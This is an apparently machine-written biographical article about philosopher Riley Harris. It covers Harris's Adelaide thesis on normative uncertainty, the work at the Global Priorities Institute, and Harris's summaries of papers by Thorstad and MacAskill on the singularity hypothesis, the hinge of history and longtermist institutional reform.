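# Riley Harris: philosopher and writer of research summaries for the Global Priorities Institute

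## Education, funding and positions

Riley Harris is a philosopher who studied economics and then philosophy at the University of Adelaide in Australia, worked at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) in Oxford, and wrote plain-language summaries of the institute's research papers. Harris's own research began in decision theory, which asks how to rank options whose outcomes are uncertain, and has since moved to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and whether such systems could be conscious. Harris's work is of interest mainly because it both contributes to a small, technical literature and explains it to people outside the field. Some of that literature's conclusions, if correct, would change where governments and donors should spend their money.

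The literature grew up around effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Global priorities research is academic work on which problems to put first when trying to do the most good. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, defines it a little more broadly in its topic guide entry *Global priorities research*, as any research that helps decide how to allocate finite resources most cost-effectively. This includes even work on the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of other civilisations).

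The ideas of longtermism and existential risk also shape much of the field. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermists tend to care a great deal about existential risks because such a catastrophe would destroy the lives or prospects of people now alive, along with everything that might have come after them.

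### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened at the University of Oxford in 2018 and worked in philosophy, economics and psychology. In its account of its own history, GPI describes its mission as addressing unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, impartially understood, and getting other academics to work on them. For much of this time, GPI's research focused mainly on longtermism because, as it explained in a research agenda, it considered longtermist ideas plausible, underexplored and likely to have radical implications if correct.

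The institute published in journals and ran a working paper series with papers by its own staff and outside scholars. The topics went well beyond the far future and included animal welfare, the economics of shrinking populations, charitable giving, and the moral status of digital minds. Eighteen of the philosophy papers on the institute's final list of publications have a link to a summary. GPI also ran 20 academic workshops, two memorial lecture series (named after the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson), a summer fellowship for early-career researchers, and a training programme for economists about to start doctorates.

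GPI closed at the end of July 2025. Some of the activity around it has continued at Oxford. In the June 2026 issue of their Digital Minds Newsletter, Will, Mitch and colleagues announced a sixteenth Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research for later that month.

### Adelaide, 2019 to 2021

Harris has a bachelor's degree in economics and a research master's in philosophy, both from Adelaide. The date of the economics degree is not on record. The Master of Philosophy thesis, *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* (Harris 2021), gives the period of work as February 2019 to October 2021 and the supervisors as Antony Eagle and Garrett Cullity. It consists of three essays on deciding under uncertainty, including uncertainty about how to decide.

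Harris held an Australian Government Research Training Program Scholarship and an Adelaide University Master of Philosophy Scholarship. Harris also received grants from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism; the Centre on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering in the future; and the Australasian Association of Philosophy, the discipline's professional body in the region. Harris does not give the amounts.

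The funding mainly gave Harris more time. In *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, an author's note with the same title as the thesis, published by the Effective Thesis programme on 19 July 2022, Harris explains that Australian research master's degrees usually run for two years and that outside funding made it possible to extend the research a little. The thesis took about two years and eight months. Harris credits its originality partly to the extra time and partly to the Australian format, in which students can usually research whatever they want, "like a mini PhD".

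How Harris came to effective altruism is only partly on record. The thesis's acknowledgements include David Janků and Effective Thesis, a programme that helps students choose research topics with an eye to their social value, among those Harris thanks for advice, book suggestions, or chances to teach or attend courses. By 2022 Harris was recommending the programme to other students. Harris also presented half-finished ideas from the thesis to an Effective Altruism Club, at conferences of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, at colloquia and a philosophy club in Adelaide, and at seminars at the Australian National University, which Harris visited with the help of the philosopher Katie Steele. These records show contact with the movement by October 2021 at the latest, but not whether Harris became interested in effective altruism or decision theory first.

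The thesis opens with a question familiar to effective altruists. Harris sits in a café in Adelaide and wonders whether the money spent on coffee should have gone to someone poor, or to research that might lower the chance of a deadly pandemic.

In the 2022 note, Harris admitted finding it hard to see the direct use of any single piece of theoretical research. Harris instead defended the value of ethics and decision theory as a whole, to which one thesis adds a very small part. As examples, Harris cited the influence of early utilitarians on the abolition of slavery in the British Empire and of Peter Singer on effective altruism and the animal rights movement, but added that neither case had been checked closely enough to be sure it holds up. Harris also made the longtermist argument that human power has grown enormously in a few centuries and people may one day hand most of their decisions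 to autonomous systems, so improving the values behind those decisions could be worth far more than past work in ethics has been.

### From thesis to institute

Harris's master's research overlapped with GPI's before Harris took the job in Oxford. Harris describes the thesis as related to *Moral Uncertainty*, a 2020 book by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord that GPI lists among its own publications. The thesis's first essay builds on a model by Philip Trammell, an economist whom GPI lists as a research affiliate. Harris thanks Bykvist and Trammell for their help, along with Hayden Wilkinson, whom GPI lists among its staff.

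Harris was supporting research at GPI in July 2022, according to a biographical line on the Effective Thesis page. The author biography in Reletter's directory entry for *Million Year View*, a blog Harris later started, gives the position as research assistant. Harris had therefore started by the summer of 2022 and left by the time that biography was written, but the exact dates are not public. Harris is not listed as an author on any of the philosophy papers in the institute's final list, which fits a supporting role. Harris's most visible work connected with GPI is the summaries of its papers.

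### The blog and its grant

On 4 September 2023 Harris announced a blog called Million Year View in a short forum post, *Announcing Million Year View* (2023), under the username rileyharris. Harris promised to distil research relevant to effective altruism and longtermism, on topics ranging from existential risk, AI alignment and decision theory to cash transfers and forecasting, and asked readers which research they wanted covered.

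Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $65,000 to Harris for a blog "summarizing and communicating ideas related to global priorities research". It did not name the blog or date the grant, and Harris did not mention funding in the announcement. The blog is almost certainly Million Year View, since the description fits and Harris's author biography credits Open Philanthropy and another grantmaker, Macroscopic Ventures, with supporting the research and writing. The grant most likely dates from around the blog's launch in 2023, but that is a guess based on the match between the grant and the blog.

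Open Philanthropy classed the grant under its programme for growing the community of people who work on reducing global catastrophic risks, not as research funding. By that reasoning, clear summaries are worth funding because they may bring readers into the field. The blog's planned range was wider than that programme, since some of the topics Harris announced, especially cash transfers, have little to do with catastrophes.

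Million Year View appeared irregularly and slowed to one post in roughly a year. Reletter classes it as a weekly publication but had counted only 17 issues by the time the newest post was about a year old and the three before it were about two years old. The newest post was about whether AI systems could introspect on their own possible consciousness. One of the older posts had first appeared on GPI's website, so the blog partly republished the institute's summaries. It is unclear whether Harris has formally ended the blog.

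### The Longview report

Around the time of the launch, Harris also co-wrote a much larger popular report, *What if the 1% gave 10%?*, which works out what the world could buy if its richest people gave far more to charity. It was published by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Harris is the second of five named authors, after Moorhouse; Kit Harris, the fourth, is a different person. The report refined the figures from an April 2023 TED talk on the same premise by Natalie Cargill, another of the authors. It also cites a newspaper article from July 2023, so it dates from that month or later.

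If the richest 1% each gave 10% of their income or 2.5% of their net worth, whichever is higher, the total would exceed $5.2 trillion a year. The authors estimate that existing charity worldwide is under $1.6 trillion a year, generously assuming that every country gives as much in proportion to its wealth as the United States does. The difference is the headline figure of at least $3.5 trillion in new money in a single year.

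The rest of the report describes how to spend the money. The largest share, $1.22 trillion, goes to clean water and sanitation for everyone, and the smallest, $1.5 billion, to a tenfold increase in funding for projects that make advanced AI safe and beneficial. Most of the costings scale up someone else's estimate. For extreme poverty, Moorhouse and colleagues started with a Brookings figure of $100 billion, the cost of lifting everyone above the poverty line if each person received exactly the amount they needed. They then allowed for overheads, payments above the minimum, money that would reach people already above the line, and inflation, which brought the total to $258 billion for one year.

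The disease estimate is the part of the report that Harris has discussed in public. The estimated cost of massively suppressing or eradicating tuberculosis, malaria and HIV is $219 billion, about 6% of the total. Harris said the team adjusted figures from existing reports, including some from the World Health Organization. Harris has been more cautious than the report's wording, saying that this sum would probably not eradicate the three diseases. The target for tuberculosis was to cut deaths by about 90%, and Harris said the last tenth might cost much more than the rest, but claimed no expertise on the point. There is no record of which of the five authors made which estimates, so the costings are best read as joint work.

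### Present position

Harris appears to be a doctoral student at Oxford. Reletter reproduces an author biography that describes Harris as a PhD student there and the GPI job as a past position. The biography is undated, but it appears beside three posts from a blog launched in September 2023. If those posts were about two years old, the entry dates from roughly 2025 or later. Harris reports spending several months considering which philosophy PhD project would be most effective and settling on AI consciousness.

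The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, also lists Oxford University in its online profile *Riley Harris*. The profile includes the abstracts of two papers in progress, on AI risk and on shutting AI systems down. Neither this profile nor the previous source is dated or comes from the university, and neither shows when the doctorate began or whether Harris has finished it.

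The latest dated evidence is from June 2026, when Will and colleagues reported on a piece by Atheer Al-Khalfa and Riley Harris replying to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had declared the AI model Claude conscious. They gave no affiliation for either writer, and the name Riley Harris is too common to identify the philosopher by itself, but the co-author makes the identification fairly safe. Harris thanks an Atheer Al-Khalfa for comments in the thesis, and the University of Adelaide staff profile *Mr Atheer Al-Khalfa* lists a master's in philosophy there in 2019 and 2020, when Harris was taking the same degree. Harris was thus still writing about AI consciousness in mid-2026, but whether as a student, a graduate or in some other post is unconfirmed.

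## The master's thesis on deciding when unsure how to decide

Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or decision theory is correct. It can remain even when all the facts are known. A donor might know exactly how a gift would affect people alive now and people born in a century, and still not know how to weigh one group against the other. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative uncertainty*, proposed treating this uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts. The decision-maker scores each option under each theory, weights the scores by how likely each theory is to be correct, and chooses the option with the highest average. Harris's three essays examine what such a procedure needs to work. The scores must share a scale, and because a person can also be unsure about the averaging rule, the uncertainty must end at some level.

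### The value of learning how to decide

Universities and funders pay people to study how to make decisions, and Harris begins by asking whether this research is worth what society spends on it. Harris measures the value of information by the most a rational agent should give up to get it. Economists have long used this measure for information about facts, and Harris applies it to learning which decision theory is correct.

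Under expected utility theory, the standard view, an agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends an alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, that allows the agent to be more cautious. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome, which is the guaranteed minimum, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by an adjusted probability. If the adjustment squares the probability, a one-half chance of an improvement counts as only one-quarter.

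An agent torn between these theories needs to compare their scores, but the mathematics behind a decision theory usually fixes only how it ranks options. Anyone can stretch or shift its numbers without changing a single choice. For example, ninety-nine times expected utility plus seven gives the same ranking as expected utility. Harris fixes the scale with outcomes that involve no risk. The agent already knows how much each outcome is worth, so every theory should give a sure outcome worth 40 a score of 40. Each theory also equates any gamble with some sure outcome, so gambles can be compared across theories too. Cautious theories give gambles lower scores, but Harris argues that this does not leave those theories without influence, because being cautious means scoring gambles low. The method works only if the agent has no doubts about the value of the outcomes.

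As an illustration not taken from the thesis, suppose an agent must choose between a sure 40 and a bet that pays 100 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. The bet is worth 50 under expected utility and 25 under a risk-averse theory that squares the probability. An agent who gives each theory a credence of one half and averages their values scores the bet at 37.5, so takes the sure 40. Now suppose the agent can first learn which theory is correct. If it is expected utility, the agent takes the bet, worth 50. If it is the risk-averse theory, the agent takes the sure 40. The average is 45, which is 5 more than the sure 40, so the information is worth 5.

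Harris proves that free information is never harmful under a general condition called weak evaluation dominance: whatever the agent learns, the best option afterwards must look at least as good as the best option did before. In the illustration, the agent starts with an option worth 40 and ends with one worth 50 or 40, so the condition holds. The proof also assumes natural boundedness, which means that no theory values a gamble above its best possible outcome or below its worst. Harris considers this undeniable, because someone who broke the rule could end up paying more for a lottery ticket than its largest prize. Given this assumption, the prospect of learning cannot be valued below its worst outcome, and when the condition holds, even that outcome is no worse than staying ignorant.

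Some information fails the condition. Harris imagines a theory called Worse, which ranks an agent's options in the same order as before but gives them all lower scores. Bad news about facts usually helps people choose. For example, someone who learns that they have lost their job can call off buying a car on credit. An agent who learns that Worse is correct makes the same choice as before but thinks less of it. Many agents would still risk learning this because they might also learn other things, but Harris argues that some bounded ways of valuing options would lead an agent to decline the information. Earlier theorists had proved a similar result about facts, that only agents who maximise expected utility will always accept free information.

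Harris's model also has to allow for doubt about how to handle doubt, so Harris borrows a structure from Trammell's *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty* (2021). Ordinary decision theories sit at level one. Theories at level two score options for someone unsure about level one, and so on without end. Trammell proved that, under certain conditions, the hierarchy converges on a precise value for each option. One of these conditions is the analogue principle, according to which whichever theory is correct at level one is correct at every level.

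Harris rejects the principle because it makes an agent count the same doubts again at each level. Harris compares this to a parliament that meets infinitely many times with the same members. If one member is an extremist and there is no opposing extremist, each decision shifts slightly, and the shifts add up until the extremist decides everything. This does happen with the most extreme theories. For example, an agent might have 99% credence in expected utility and 1% in Maximin, which values an option only by its worst outcome. The expected-utility score for the bet above then falls from 50 at level one to 49.5 at level two, to about 18 a hundred levels up, and towards zero in the limit.

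But the objection applies to fewer theories than Harris supposes. One of Trammell's conditions, which Harris lists, requires every theory to be "compromising", meaning that its score must fall strictly between the highest and lowest scores from the level below. The squaring theory meets this condition, though Maximin does not, and the disagreement then shrinks from level to level. With half credence in each theory, the scores for the bet start at 50 and 25, move to 37.5 and 31.25, and converge on about 33.3. The agent ends up more cautious than a single round of averaging would imply, so there is some double counting, but the cautious theory never determines the result alone. In the formal proof, Harris assumes that the most cautious score stays the same at every level, which is true for Maximin but not for less cautious theories. Harris later acknowledged in a forum post, *Key points of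 my thesis*, that the arguments might not be good and that the principle might be defensible.

### Russell's oracle

Harris knew of no one else who had explored the value of information under this kind of uncertainty. But the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell had written a paper on it dated July 2021, three months before the thesis, and neither work cites the other. *The Value of Normative Information* (Russell 2021) describes Rita, who can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or gamble it on a coin flip for a mug worth 96. She gives equal credence to expected utility and to the squaring rule, and an oracle offers to tell her which is correct. Consulting the oracle scores lower than simply gambling under both theories, by 40 to 48 under expected utility and 22 to 24 under the squaring rule. The gamble therefore also has the higher average score, 36 against 31.

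The problem comes from applying each theory to cases in which it is false. If Rita hears that the squaring rule is correct, she will keep her sticker, which is a mistake under expected utility. Russell proposes using each theory to score options only on the supposition that the theory is correct. Consulting the oracle then scores 48 if expected utility is right and 32 if the squaring rule is right, and its average of 40 makes it the best option.

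The figure of 5 in the earlier illustration depends on the same step. Without it, learning first is a gamble with a quarter chance of 100, a quarter chance of nothing and a half chance of 40. That gamble is worth 45 under expected utility and about 26 under the squaring rule, which averages to less than 36. The agent would do better to take the sure 40 without learning first.

Russell also shows that an agent who always values this kind of information, and who thinks risk aversion might be rational, must sometimes refuse free facts. Russell's example is a bet on two coin flips, with a sure 23 as the alternative. If expected utility is correct, the bet pays 23 whatever happens. If the squaring rule is correct, it pays 96 for two heads, nothing for heads then tails, and 32 if the first coin lands tails. Under the squaring rule the bet is worth 22, so the agent should pass. But once the agent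 has seen the first coin, the bet is worth 24 after heads and 32 after tails, so the agent will take it either way. Looking at the coin therefore leads for certain to a bet that the agent currently thinks worse than the alternative, so the agent should not look.

For an agent who is sure of the squaring rule, Harris's equation for the value of information implies the opposite advice. Under this equation, the agent scores how good the best option will look after each message. Here that is 24 or 32, which comes to 26 under the squaring rule, more than 23. Harris considers a related worry about an agent who reads only books that favour an optimistic theory, and replies that this agent must have irrational beliefs, since they already know which way the books will push them. The reply does not cover Russell's case, because looking at a fair coin involves no irrational beliefs.

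Russell finds the conflict "quite puzzling" and does not settle whether to give up the value of normative information, the value of facts, or both. The paper also offers a different way to put theories on a common scale. If learning any normative truth, even a partial one, is worthwhile, then the overall ranking of options must come from adding up one score per theory. Those scores only have to respect each theory's own ranking, so Russell does not need to assume beforehand that the theories are comparable. Harris does assume this, and uses sure outcomes to make the comparison.

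### Comparing moral theories

Moral theories disagree about what outcomes are worth, so Harris's method for decision theories does not apply to them. In the second essay, Harris defends weak comparability, the view that people can sometimes but not always tell which of two theories gives the stronger reason.

In a case Harris takes from MacAskill and Ord, a doctor named Jill has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would give Anne a life worth 50 or Charlotte a life worth 100, and half each would give both a life worth 49. Jill thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts the same as human welfare. Splitting the vial is not the best act on either view, so someone who always follows the likelier theory would never do it. But its average value across the two views is 73.5, compared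 with 50 for giving the whole vial to either patient, and Harris's intuition is that Jill should split it. Taking this average requires assuming that human welfare matters equally on both views, and critics deny that anyone can compare moral theories in this way.

The critics argue that some pairs of theories have no apparent common measure. If one theory forbids stealing and another requires it in some case because it has the best results, it is hard to see which theory has more at stake. They add that a moral theory covers what people should do if it is true, but not how its claims compare with a rival's. They also worry that a theory with very high stakes could determine a person's choices even if that person thinks it improbable.

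Harris replies that some pairs may be comparable even if a few are not. Someone who thinks a cow might matter as much as a human, and who only slightly prefers a burger to gnocchi, can see which mistake would be worse. Harris treats judgements like this as evidence for a theory of comparison to explain, so the lack of a finished theory is no reason to discard them. Harris also defends giving weight to unlikely possibilities when the stakes are high, as people sensibly do when they insure their homes against fires they do not expect.

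MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord have proposed a way to compare every pair of theories. They normalise each theory by rescaling its scores to have the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread across the options. This gives the theories equal weight before credences are applied. Harris thinks this is the best statistical method available but that it still fails. Suppose someone who thought animals mattered much less than humans comes to think they matter equally. This person may have raised their estimate of animals or lowered their estimate of humans, and the first change creates a stronger reason to avoid meat than the second. The scores spread in the same pattern either way, so any method that uses only the pattern must give the same answer for both.

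Harris presents this as an impossibility theorem: no statistical method can give every act an exact score, treat theories consistently and respect intuitions about the strength of reasons. It is a counterexample rather than a theorem, because the requirement about intuitions has no formal definition and a defender of normalisation could give up the intuition. Harris admits that doing so may be the least bad choice if other accounts do no better.

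Harris's most original argument in the essay starts from Derek Parfit's view of personal identity, on which a person is something like a series of selves linked by psychological continuity. People can often tell that one period of their life went better than another. If different selves lived those periods, these judgements already compare welfare between something like different people. Comparing welfare between people has much the same formal structure as comparing moral theories, so anyone who rejects all comparison between theories would have trouble explaining how their own life could have had better and worse times. But the analogy is strained, because someone comparing two periods of their life can remember both and judge them by one set of values, while rival moral theories share no such standpoint.

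If only weak comparability holds, the model from the first essay cannot cover moral uncertainty in general. Harris concludes that anyone applying it to moral uncertainty must work case by case.

### Stopping the regress

In the third essay, Harris discusses the regress problem. A person can doubt the rule they use for deciding under uncertainty, then doubt the rule for handling that doubt, and so on without end. Harris's example is Ada, who sets environmental policy and does not know how much weight to give future generations. She could average over the possible weights or use the most likely one. To choose between them she needs a further rule, which she may doubt too.

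An agent could halt the regress simply by adopting, at every level, the rule of picking the worst option, but Harris wants a solution that is also plausibly rational. One existing proposal, which Harris draws from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, is to reason up the levels as far as the agent can and then decide. Trammell's is to find the value on which the levels converge.

Harris objects that both are too demanding. In one example, Baxter is on the way to an important presentation, exactly on time, and sees a five-cent coin in the street. It is not obvious whether Baxter should pick it up. Five cents is very little, yet earning it in two seconds works out to $90 an hour. But Baxter clearly should not sit down in the gutter and reason about it until exhausted. Similarly, someone who sees a drowning child should not stop to calculate a point of convergence.

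Harris's own rule is "when forced, do your best". Baxter can take the coin, leave it, or go on thinking. Since going on thinking is itself a choice, Baxter is forced to choose at every moment and should pick whatever seems best at the time. Thinking longer about the coin could gain at most five cents and could make Baxter late, so Baxter should stop almost at once. Ada's decision may affect millions of people, so she should think for much longer.

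Harris's section on arbitrary evaluation discusses only agents with unlimited powers of reasoning, so the rule itself has to explain why stopping at one level rather than another isn't arbitrary. Under the rule, the stopping point depends on the likely benefits and drawbacks of more thought. The benefit can never exceed the gap between the best and worst options, and it shrinks as the agent settles their doubts or learns that they cannot settle them. Harris argues that even an agent able to reason forever should stop if thinking used any energy, because otherwise it would use up the universe's energy to learn a little more. Harris sets aside agents that think without using any resources as physically impossible.

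This shows that there is a reason to stop at that point, but Baxter still needs some view about how to weigh the costs of thinking, and could doubt that view too. Harris answers that the initial judgement can be quick and unreflective. Harris also concedes that the rule doesn't help someone who doubts the rule itself, but claims that its rivals do no better. Russell instead holds that what a person should do depends on the correct way of combining theories, whether or not anyone can tell which way that is, so doubt about it adds no further level. That ends the regress but may leave Ada with no idea what to do, and Harris's rule is meant for people in her position.

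### Harris's doubts and the later literature

In the 2022 author's note, Harris was "pretty pessimistic" about the results on information value and thought someone could probably find a much better way to set up the problem. Harris also wished to have spent more time on real decisions, and was unsure whether the original argument for weak comparability and the solution to the regress would hold up once fully worked out. *Key points of my thesis* describes that solution as "pretty general and vague". Harris was still confident that people can compare decision theories, and claimed not to understand why others doubt it.

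The doubts about practical use are well founded, because to check weak evaluation dominance, an agent must know how good their best option would look after every possible message. A funder deciding whether to support research in decision theory does not know this. Harris suggested using the model to work through particular important decisions, or building rival models and comparing them.

No published reply to the three essays is on record. The PhilArchive page for Harris's thesis lists 105 downloads, all from the six months before the count, so the thesis may have been new to the site then. Work on the regress has continued. Tarsney's *Metanormative regress* (2024) presents a proposal that Harris had discussed from a manuscript, and Pamela Robinson, whom Harris thanks in the thesis, published "The AI-design regress" in 2025.

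## Summaries of Global Priorities Institute papers

At GPI, Harris summarised other people's papers for readers who were unlikely to read the originals. He gave effective altruists a short account of academics' conclusions, whereas much of GPI's work aimed to interest academics in effective altruists' questions.

Harris wrote at least six of the eighteen summaries linked from the Global Priorities Institute's final publications list, according to their bylines. These bylines appear on the summaries themselves, not on the index page, *Summaries of GPI's working papers*. Three of the six cover papers by the philosopher David Thorstad: *Against the singularity hypothesis*, *The scope of longtermism* and *High risk, low reward*. Two cover William MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* and *When should an effective altruist donate?*, and one covers *Longtermist institutional reform*,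 by Tyler John and MacAskill. Rhys Southan wrote another of the eighteen, on *The weight of suffering*.

Harris probably wrote a few more summaries. In an undated forum comment, Harris listed eight in progress. Three are among the six above, one of them under the paper's earlier title. GPI marks three of the other papers, *In defence of fanaticism*, *Doomsday rings twice* and *Simulation expectation*, as having summaries, but not the remaining two. The institute was already posting summaries in April 2022, three months before the first record of Harris working there, so other people may have written the earliest ones.

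The three summaries discussed below are roughly 750 to 1,100 words long, excluding notes and references. GPI put the summaries on its website and shared them on the EA Forum, sometimes jointly with Harris. Some also appeared on van der Merwe and Stafforini's *Future Matters Reader*, a podcast of written work read aloud. Its March 2023 episode on the hinge of history lasts seven minutes and leaves out the footnotes.

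A summary reports the view of the paper's author and is not evidence of what Harris thinks. When a reader questioned the summary of a 2019 paper, Harris replied, as rileyharris, that "The post has to reflect the content of the paper", and added the paper's date to the post. Harris gave personal opinions elsewhere, such as in a comment on one of Thorstad's papers. Harris pointed out the odd result that, in the paper's model, permanently cutting existential risk to zero would be infinitely valuable, even if the risk had been tiny and each future century was barely worth having.

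### Thorstad on the singularity hypothesis

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than humans. The idea is that an AI that improves its own design also gets better at designing, so each improvement makes the next one easier. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad focuses on how fast and for how long intelligence would have to grow for this to happen.

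Exponential growth is often too slow to produce the rapid rise in intelligence that advocates predict. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and the curve approaches infinity at a fixed date. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase takes 17.9 months, and the curve approaches infinity at month 18. Thorstad warns against extending such curves. World population had been growing hyperbolically, for example, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

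Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that a claim this extraordinary needs correspondingly strong evidence. The other four are reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Good ideas become harder to find. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because firms spent vastly more on research. The productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold.
- One bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's components can run faster and the rest cannot, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster.
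- Physical limits get in the way. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together risks overheating.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than hardware. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but many people would doubt that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

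Thorstad then argues that the two leading philosophical defences of the hypothesis are too weak to overcome these doubts. David Chalmers claims that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person and helped to create the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that returns will continue through many rounds of self-improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries were also more intelligent than he was but worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability differ.

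In Bostrom's argument, the rate at which intelligence grows equals optimisation power (design effort, weighted by quality) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence). Suppose a system's optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is proportional to *I* and therefore exponential. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so that growth is proportional to *I*². He bases this on the claim that computing systems have doubled in capacity about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant and that hardware capacity is not intelligence, so the record suggests that recalcitrance is rising.

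If Thorstad is right, the best-known argument for existential risk from AI, made by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, loses one of its main premises. Without a sudden jump in intelligence, it is harder to see how one AI system could gain control of the world before anyone could respond.

### The summary beside the paper

Harris's May 2024 summary condenses the paper's thirty pages to about a thousand words. It follows the paper's overall order and keeps the eighteen-fold fall in productivity, the transistor counts and the Turing example. Harris moved the demand for strong evidence into the introduction, so the summary has four headings for reasons to doubt, compared with the paper's five. It omits the examples from drug development and farming, and Thorstad's comparison of research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first.

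To explain bottlenecks, Harris replaced the arithmetic about algorithms with the image of liquid leaving a bottle through its narrow neck. This is easier to picture, but it doesn't show that one component in ten can be enough to limit progress, as in Thorstad's example.

Harris's most important cut is the discussion of growth rates. Harris describes the hypothesis by its timescale, with AI taking "years or months at the most" to far surpass the most intelligent human, and does not distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth. The summary therefore omits much of the reason Thorstad considers the claim so extreme.

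Harris's account of Bostrom is also less accurate than the rest. He never mentions recalcitrance, and he presents Bostrom's scenarios as reasons to think that a great deal of design effort will go into AI, whereas in the paper they are reasons to think that intelligence will be easy to increase. In one scenario, an AI system improves by absorbing the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that larger datasets help but sees no reason to think they would suddenly produce superintelligence.

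Harris is careful about the implications, writing that doubts about a singularity weaken the case for worrying about AI only to the extent that the worry rests on something like Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument. Thorstad's final version adds that arguments that don't rely on a singularity have their own problems, such as explaining how slower or less powerful systems could cause an existential catastrophe and why people should act now. Harris leaves this out, but may have worked from an earlier draft. An earlier forum summary by Nicholas Kruus also leaves it out, and quotes a sentence that Thorstad later reworded. Kruus included all five reasons and the point about hyperbolic growth in an outline closer to the paper's structure, but Harris's summary is easier to read straight through.

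### The dispute over growth

One forum commenter, who had read only Harris's summary, objected that Thorstad conflates a fast takeoff with a slower one that is still hyperbolic. The commenter argued that standard economic models predict hyperbolic growth even when ideas become harder to find, provided AI can do most useful work and economic output can be turned into more AI workers. Someone defending the paper replied that diminishing returns are only one of its five reasons for doubt and that Thorstad never calls them decisive. On this reading, Thorstad asks for a positive argument strong enough to outweigh all five. The defender added that the paper is about growth in intelligence, which is separate from economic growth.

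The objection may stem partly from what Harris cut, because the paper does discuss hyperbolic growth and acknowledges that some models of it include diminishing returns. But the commenter still has a point. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also doubles the amount of research that AI can do. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and an infinite series of doublings would take only four times as long as the first. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the last, progress would slow down. Progress speeds up only if the supply of research grows faster than its difficulty, as a commenter on Kruus's summary also argued.

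Thorstad's own figures for chips do not settle this. Productivity fell eighteen-fold over 43 years, with a doubling every two years, so each doubling took roughly 15% more effort than the last. That rise is slow enough to allow acceleration if the supply of research doubled each time. Thorstad's case therefore depends heavily on bottlenecks and on the claim that better hardware brings much smaller gains in ability.

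### Two papers on the long term

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) asks whether people today have an unusual chance to influence the future. Harris introduces the question through the choice between spending money on doing good now and investing it to do good later. An altruist who does not mind when their money does good could invest it, and at 5% a year $1 would become about $17,000 in 200 years. Spending now makes more sense if today's opportunities are much better than later ones will be, but MacAskill argues that they probably are not.

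One of MacAskill's arguments is based on how many people could live in the future. If people settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, each with Earth's population, about a trillion trillion people would be yet to live. Before considering any evidence, the chance that a given person alive today is among the million most influential would be about one in a million trillion. His other argument is that influence has grown over time as people have learned more, and that this trend should continue. Harris presents this second argument as two premises and a conclusion, and illustrates it with a wealthy European altruist in 1600, who would not have known about most existential risks or been able to do much about them.

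Harris also illustrates how much evidence the hinge claim would need. Even if only 100 million people are yet to live, raising its probability from one in 100 million to one in ten would take evidence about 3 million times as strong as a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison makes the gap sound larger than it is. Harris takes one such trial to multiply the odds by about three, and independent results multiply together, so fifteen trials pointing the same way would be enough, though nobody has evidence of that quality about the importance of the present century.

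MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. Humanity lives on one planet, where a single disaster could end it, and technology is advancing at a rate that cannot last. Harris gives these points a fair amount of space before explaining why MacAskill thinks they are too weak. The summary covers only MacAskill's paper, so it does not mention *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), a GPI paper in which his colleague Mogensen had already criticised both of his main arguments and found ambiguities in the definition of influence.

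The summary of John and MacAskill's *Longtermist Institutional Reform* is more like a policy briefing. John and MacAskill argue that governments neglect future generations because politicians may not care about them, may not know how policies will affect them, or may lose elections by helping them. Harris sets out these causes and then four proposed reforms, ending with the most radical:

- Independent research institutes inside government would study long-term trends, and ministers would have to respond to their advice.
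- A permanent assembly of randomly chosen citizens would speak for future generations, with terms of perhaps two years.
- New legislation would need a statement of its expected effects on future people, much like existing environmental impact statements.
- An upper house would represent future generations and have to approve all laws. Its members would receive a pension decades later, based on how well their cohort had served those generations.

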